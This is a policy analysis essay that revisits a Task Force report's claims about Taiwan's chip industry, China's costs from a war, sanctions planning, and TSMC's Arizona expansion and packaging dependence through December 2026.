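China has also become better at making its own chips. In August 2023, two months after the report came out, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7nm processor that SMIC had made in China. In Bloomberg's 2026 model, China stops exporting older kinds of chip during a war and keeps them for its own factories, which would then face a shortfall of about 30 percent. This probably explains much of the drop in China's estimated loss from 16.7 to 11 percent. Leonard's figures imply a loss of only about 7 percent. Bloomberg changed its data and methods between versions, so the drop does not measure China's progress. Still, a Chinese official who trusted these models would have expected a war to cost China less in 2026 than in 2024.

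Besides chips, China would lose trade through the Taiwan Strait, and building more fabs would not prevent that loss. In 2024 a third of China's imports passed through the strait, according to IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Chinese ships also use it to carry goods from southern factories to northern ports, and moving those goods overland can cost three times as much.

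### Invading to seize the fabs

The Task Force disagreed with analysts who think Taiwan's chip industry makes an attack more likely. These analysts argue that China could seize the fabs, solve its own shortage and then deny chips to the United States. But according to the Task Force, China wanted Taiwan long before there was a chip industry. China also could not run the fabs, because Taiwan's engineers would flee or refuse to work, and the plants need continued access to American and allied technology and equipment.

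This argument has held up well. Pham and Scholten make a similar one, and add that if TSMC could produce its best chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a strong reason to invade. Bloomberg's analysts pointed out that many military targets in Taiwan are close to its industrial centres, so even precise strikes might damage the fabs. They also thought Washington might extend its export controls to the island if China took over the industry peacefully.

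SMIC's 7nm chip is some evidence that Chinese engineers could do more than the Task Force believed when it called China "wholly incapable" of operating Taiwan's fabs. But SMIC made the chip with machines older than ASML's extreme ultraviolet ones, which have never been delivered to China because the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019. Any that China captured in Taiwan would still need parts and servicing.

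China might still gain from a war that closed TSMC's fabs, even if it couldn't run them. It already has trouble buying the best AI chips, and American companies would lose them too. This would make sense as a motive only if the United States lost more than China did. China loses considerably more in Bloomberg's February 2026 estimates, and the two countries lose about the same in the figures Leonard reported in June.

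### Sanctions and trade

The Task Force wanted Beijing to know in advance the economic cost of attacking Taiwan. It proposed that the United States and its allies prepare sanctions that would begin as soon as China blockaded or invaded the island, and that American officials show China the package beforehand. The package would start from the sanctions on Russia and could add harsher financial measures. The Task Force admitted that this "will not be decisive", since Xi had probably allowed for sanctions already and the threat of sanctions had not stopped Putin. It hoped that a prepared package would at least convince Xi that many large economies would act at once.

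Xi has reasons to doubt it. China supplied 19 percent of American imports, nearly 26 percent of Japan's and nearly 23 percent of the European Union's, while each of them supplied a much smaller share of China's imports. These shares show only who would run short of goods, and China would also lose customers, including Americans, who bought $537 billion of its products in 2022. China's position is strongest in materials that others cannot quickly replace. It had 85 percent of the world's capacity for processing rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, and it tried out restrictions on critical minerals in 2025. It has also passed laws to punish companies that comply with foreign sanctions, and has stockpiled oil and food.

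The Task Force therefore wanted the United States and its allies to buy less from China. This would make sanctions easier to impose, but it would also weaken them, because China would have less trade to lose.

Taiwan's own position was worse, because China, including Hong Kong, accounted for 30 percent of its trade, while Taiwan accounted for less than 5 percent of China's. Beijing had used this advantage selectively, banning Taiwanese pineapples in 2021 but still buying chips, which it could not get elsewhere. The chips therefore do give Taiwan some protection against economic pressure.

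To counter such bans, the Task Force proposed an Indo-Pacific Economic Coalition of the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, which together supplied nearly 35 percent of China's imports. Its members would respond to a ban on any of them with joint sanctions, and a common fund could buy the goods China refused. The Task Force also called for a full trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan, partly to make it politically easier for other countries to negotiate their own agreements with Taiwan.

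Nobody has created the coalition, and the European Union's 2023 law against economic coercion protects only the EU and its members. Taiwan has become less dependent on China, mainly because American demand for AI servers made the United States its largest export market in 2025. Washington and its allies have not announced a sanctions package, though they could have agreed on one and shown it to Beijing in private. Rhodium Group's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis*, written with the Atlantic Council, examined what the G7 countries could do and how hard it would be for them to coordinate.

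American officials have continued to give the warnings the Task Force asked for. In September 2026 Raymond Greene, head of the American Institute in Taiwan, said a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026).

European governments have listened but prepared little. Leonard reported in June that smaller groups of countries met discreetly to rehearse a crisis because Cyprus routinely vetoed any EU discussion of Taiwan, fearing a precedent for its own dispute with Turkey. In one exercise, Taiwan's chip exports fell by half, and the Europeans were confident that their economies would survive. The delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the Americans would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

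## Reducing dependence on TSMC, from the report to December 2026

The Task Force thought American self-sufficiency in chips was decades away and expected the United States to rely heavily on Taiwan for the foreseeable future. It supported these views with several percentages that sound alike but measure different things.

### What the percentages measure

Gordon and colleagues wrote that Taiwanese companies had 68 percent of the market for making chips in 2021. This is their share of the foundry market alone, which excludes most memory chips and the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. TSMC had 56.7 percent, UMC 7.7, Powerchip 2.4 and VIS 1.5. Samsung of South Korea, TSMC's nearest rival, had 8.5 percent. The Taiwanese share includes fabs that Taiwanese firms own abroad, because it is based on the nationality of the company.

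The concentration was much greater for leading-edge chips, with TSMC making around 90 percent of the world's supply. The Task Force also wrote that the United States got roughly 90 percent of its advanced logic chips, which do the computing in a device, from Taiwan and, "to a far lesser extent", South Korea, so Taiwan's own share must have been a little lower. Both 90 percent figures appear to come from 2021 press articles, which were two years old when the report came out.

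In its summary, the Task Force went further and called Taiwan "the primary producer of the world's semiconductors". This is true of foundry work and of advanced chips, but not of chips in general. In 2020, Taiwan had about a fifth of the world's capacity to make chips of all kinds, roughly the same as South Korea. The Task Force's claim that a war would halt the production and shipment of most of the world's chips is easier to defend, because fighting would also disrupt Chinese, South Korean and Japanese plants.

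### A limited goal

The Task Force wanted only enough capacity in the United States to make advanced logic chips for national security, data centres and "other vital applications". It thought industrial policy could not move most chipmaking there, and that pushing too hard would weaken Taiwan and help China. Beijing was already using friendly Taiwanese media to spread the idea that Washington meant to hollow out the island's economy.

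The report put no number on this, and the uses it named differ greatly in how many chips they need. Aerospace and defence accounted for 1 percent of world chip demand in 2021, and computers for 31.5 percent. A Javelin anti-tank missile needs more than 250 chips, but armies buy far fewer missiles than consumers buy phones. A few fabs could probably meet the Pentagon's needs, but supplying the data centres that run AI would take many more.

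This goal is also in some tension with the rest of the report. The Task Force argued that reliance on Taiwanese chips gave the United States a large stake in preventing a war. If the United States made its own chips, it would have less at stake. The Task Force had other reasons for defending Taiwan, but many people in Taiwan are less sure those would be enough.

The Task Force's plan for building the new capacity relied mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training. The Task Force called the law a good start. Companies had pledged nearly $200 billion of their own money since 2020, but they faced slow permitting and a severe shortage of engineers. The Task Force therefore recommended easier permitting, immigration rules that would attract and keep engineers, more federal money for basic research, and training for the technicians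 who run fabs.

The report also called for a full trade agreement with Taiwan, which was America's eighth-largest trading partner in 2021, ahead of France and India. The US government had long complained about Taiwan's restrictions on American pork and beef. President Tsai removed the biggest restrictions in 2020 but got no agreement in return. The Biden administration left Taiwan out of its main economic initiative for the Indo-Pacific and opened separate talks with it in 2022, but these did not cover market access. Because of Chinese pressure, Taiwan had free trade agreements with only two countries in the region, New Zealand and Singapore.

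### From subsidies to tariffs

The Biden administration awarded most of the CHIPS Act's manufacturing money in 2024. TSMC received $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona. Intel and Samsung, the only companies that make logic chips nearly as advanced as TSMC's, also received billions for American plants. A separate tax credit, which can be worth more than the grant for a large plant, covered 25 percent of the cost of building and equipping a fab. Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025.

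Congress also eased permitting in October 2024 by exempting many of the subsidised plants from federal environmental review. The government moved away from the Task Force's advice on immigration in September 2025, when Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign engineers.

Trump disliked the CHIPS Act and preferred tariffs, which would make companies pay for staying abroad. In 2025 he announced a 32 percent tariff on most Taiwanese goods, then lowered it to 20 percent. Chips were largely exempt, but in August he threatened a 100 percent tariff on them for companies not building in the United States. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* attributes the faster expansion in Arizona to tariff threats and to pressure from TSMC's customers. The heads of Nvidia, Apple and AMD were reportedly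 shocked in 2023 to hear how soon a Chinese invasion could disrupt their supply. It is hard to tell how much the tariffs contributed to the expansion, because booming demand for AI chips gave TSMC a reason to build more fabs anyway.

TSMC has raised its planned American investment four times.

| Announced | Total | Plan for Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
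| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | At least eight plants and other facilities |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | About 12 plants, most of them fabs |

*TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the most recent increase pays for at least four more fabs and for advanced packaging. *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) counts 12 fabs and a research centre, while other reports count packaging plants among the 12.

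In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced the outline of a trade deal. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and the US tariff on Taiwan's exports would fall from 20 to 15 percent. Machine Herald (2026) still described the agreement as a proposal in April. The Task Force wanted an agreement that would remove old trade barriers and encourage other countries to sign their own, but this one would reduce a tariff that Washington had imposed only the year before. Most Taiwanese exporters would still pay more than they did in 2023.

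On 4 December 2026 Trump attended a groundbreaking for the next phase of the Arizona site. The White House described the project as a $365 billion investment (EconoTimes, *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona*, 2026). *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) gave the same figure as a "potential" total, after TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion. But TSMC said afterwards that its total was still $265 billion, according to *One TSMC Groundbreaking in Arizona, Two Investment Totals* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-run comparison of 15 news reports. The $365 billion figure therefore seems to include July's $100 billion twice.

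Even the lower total consists largely of money that TSMC has not yet spent. Economist Scott Laing said that announcements, construction, production and jobs are separate measures and currently conflict (Stanton 2026, *TSMC Groundbreaking*). Spending on factory construction across the United States had fallen about 20 percent in a year as the large chip and battery projects begun under Biden wound down. TSMC is also looking beyond Arizona and considering Texas for a $22 billion plant (Mencinger 2026, *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*).

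### What Arizona produces

In 2023 the Task Force expected TSMC's first Arizona fab to open in 2024 and the second in 2026, and the two together to make 600,000 wafers a year. The first fab started production in late 2024, on the 4nm process. The second is late. In July 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was due to begin installing the second fab's equipment in the last quarter of the year. A third fab was to get its equipment in September 2027, and workers were preparing the ground for a fourth.

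The best recent estimate of output comes from Handel Jones, head of the research firm International Business Strategies, who thinks Arizona can make about 30,000 wafers a month, or 360,000 a year. That output, from one plant, is 60 percent of what the Task Force expected from both. Jones spoke to the New York Times for a report on the groundbreaking, and his figures here come from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's account of that report, *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026).

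Jones puts TSMC's output of advanced wafers in Taiwan at 250,000 to 300,000 a month. With Arizona's 30,000, the total is 280,000 to 330,000, and Arizona's share is 9 to 11 percent. Jones gives the share as 10 to 12 percent, which is Arizona's output divided by Taiwan's alone. If Arizona had reached the projected 50,000 wafers a month, its share would still be only 14 to 17 percent.

The delay matters less than how much of TSMC remains in Taiwan. More than 90 percent of its total capacity, including older processes, is there, according to SemiAnalysis' *tsmc overseas fabs a success*, and so are 87 percent of its employees.

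These numbers cover only TSMC. In late 2025, Intel began making chips in Arizona on a process meant to compete with TSMC's newest, though at first it mainly made its own processors. Samsung agreed that year to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas. The United States therefore now has leading-edge production, which it lacked when the Task Force wrote its report. But most companies that design advanced chips still depend on TSMC, and moving a design to another foundry means redoing much of the engineering.

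### Older processes

Wafers made in Arizona cannot replace the newest ones made in Taiwan. TSMC already makes 3nm and 2nm chips in Taiwan, which puts Arizona's 4nm process about two generations behind. Chips from a newer process can do more computing with the same electricity, which matters a great deal in a data centre. TSMC plans to open a second Arizona fab, using a 3nm process, by the third quarter of 2027. By then it expects to be making 1.6nm chips in Taiwan, so the gap will be about the same.

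TSMC's Arizona site is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If these are all phone processors, at roughly 500 to a wafer, they take up more than half of the output that Jones estimates. But Apple first put 4nm processors in its phones in 2022, and it has since moved its best models to newer processes that only TSMC's Taiwanese fabs offer.

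Taiwan's government requires TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those at home. Arizona is currently two generations behind, so the rule is not what limits it. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because the engineers who developed it work there and can get to the fab quickly when something goes wrong. Arizona would probably still get each process late if Taiwan repealed the rule.

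### Packaging AI processors

Chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Many countries have plants that can package simple chips, but AI processors need advanced packaging, which few companies can do. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, a plant mounts the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon. Very fine wiring in the silicon lets data move between the processor and the memory much faster than across an ordinary circuit board. The processor cannot work in a data centre until a plant has done this.

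TSMC can make the silicon for Nvidia's Blackwell, one of the main processors used for AI, in Arizona because Blackwell uses a 4nm process. But crucial packaging steps still took place abroad in July 2026, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026). If China blockaded Taiwan, the Arizona fab could go on making Blackwell silicon for a while, but Nvidia would have trouble turning it into finished processors. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, uses a 3nm process, so TSMC cannot yet make even its silicon in Arizona.

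Even with a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers, the United States has almost no secure supply of AI processors until the packaging moves too. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that TSMC did almost all of the world's advanced packaging and that the United States depended on Taiwan more than ever, according to CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026). The growth of AI explains why this dependence increased while TSMC was building in Arizona. Companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres that run on TSMC's chips, as OPB's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan* (2025) noted, so an interruption in supply would now do more harm to the American economy.

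Packaging is probably easier to move than fabrication, because the plants are cheaper and quicker to build. TSMC plans to package chips in Arizona and is working with outside companies in the meantime. One of them, the American firm Amkor, is building a plant nearby and expects to start production in 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and could take some of the work. But the memory in these processors comes mostly from South Korea, so a war that closed the region's ports could still hold up production.

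The Task Force hardly discussed this problem. It described packaging as a routine step usually done in Southeast Asia, which was true of ordinary chips in 2023. *Leading the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies*, the report of a later CFR Task Force on economic security, came closer to addressing it by recommending that the United States make critical inputs and components for data centres at home. Gina Raimondo, who had overseen the CHIPS Act awards as Biden's commerce secretary, co-chaired the later Task Force.

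### Half the chip market

Trump has set a much higher target than the Task Force did. In an interview reported in July 2026, he said the United States could have half of the chip market by the end of his term in January 2029. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that TSMC had already announced 16 fabs, along with advanced packaging plants, in Taiwan. He said the United States would never build that many, according to ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026).

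Trump did not explain what he meant by the chip market. American companies already account for about half of the world's chip sales because they design many of the most expensive chips, and they could keep that share without building a fab. If he meant production of advanced chips, the date is unrealistic. If TSMC has three Arizona fabs running by January 2029, each as large as the first, they would together make 90,000 wafers a month. That would be about a quarter of TSMC's advanced output if production in Taiwan did not grow. Intel and Samsung would add to the American total, but Taiwan's output is also growing.

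The idea is more plausible over a longer period. Ten fabs of that size would make 300,000 wafers a month, as many as Jones thinks TSMC makes in Taiwan now. Kung also made his comparison two weeks before TSMC expanded its Arizona plan to about 12 plants, which weakens it. But SETN reported that TSMC's largest fabs in Taiwan are bigger and more advanced than the one running in Arizona, so comparing the number of plants understates Taiwan's lead.

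Many people in Taiwan worry about the prospect that Trump welcomes. When TSMC announced its extra $100 billion investment in March 2025, opposition politicians accused the government of giving the company away. That September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips Americans need, and Taiwan's chief negotiator said she would not agree to it. Reporters asked Kung in July whether the American expansion would weaken the silicon shield, and he answered that TSMC's plans would keep Taiwan at the centre of its production. When they asked whether Washington might press TSMC for more, he said he trusted Wei, whom he called "very wise", to handle it.
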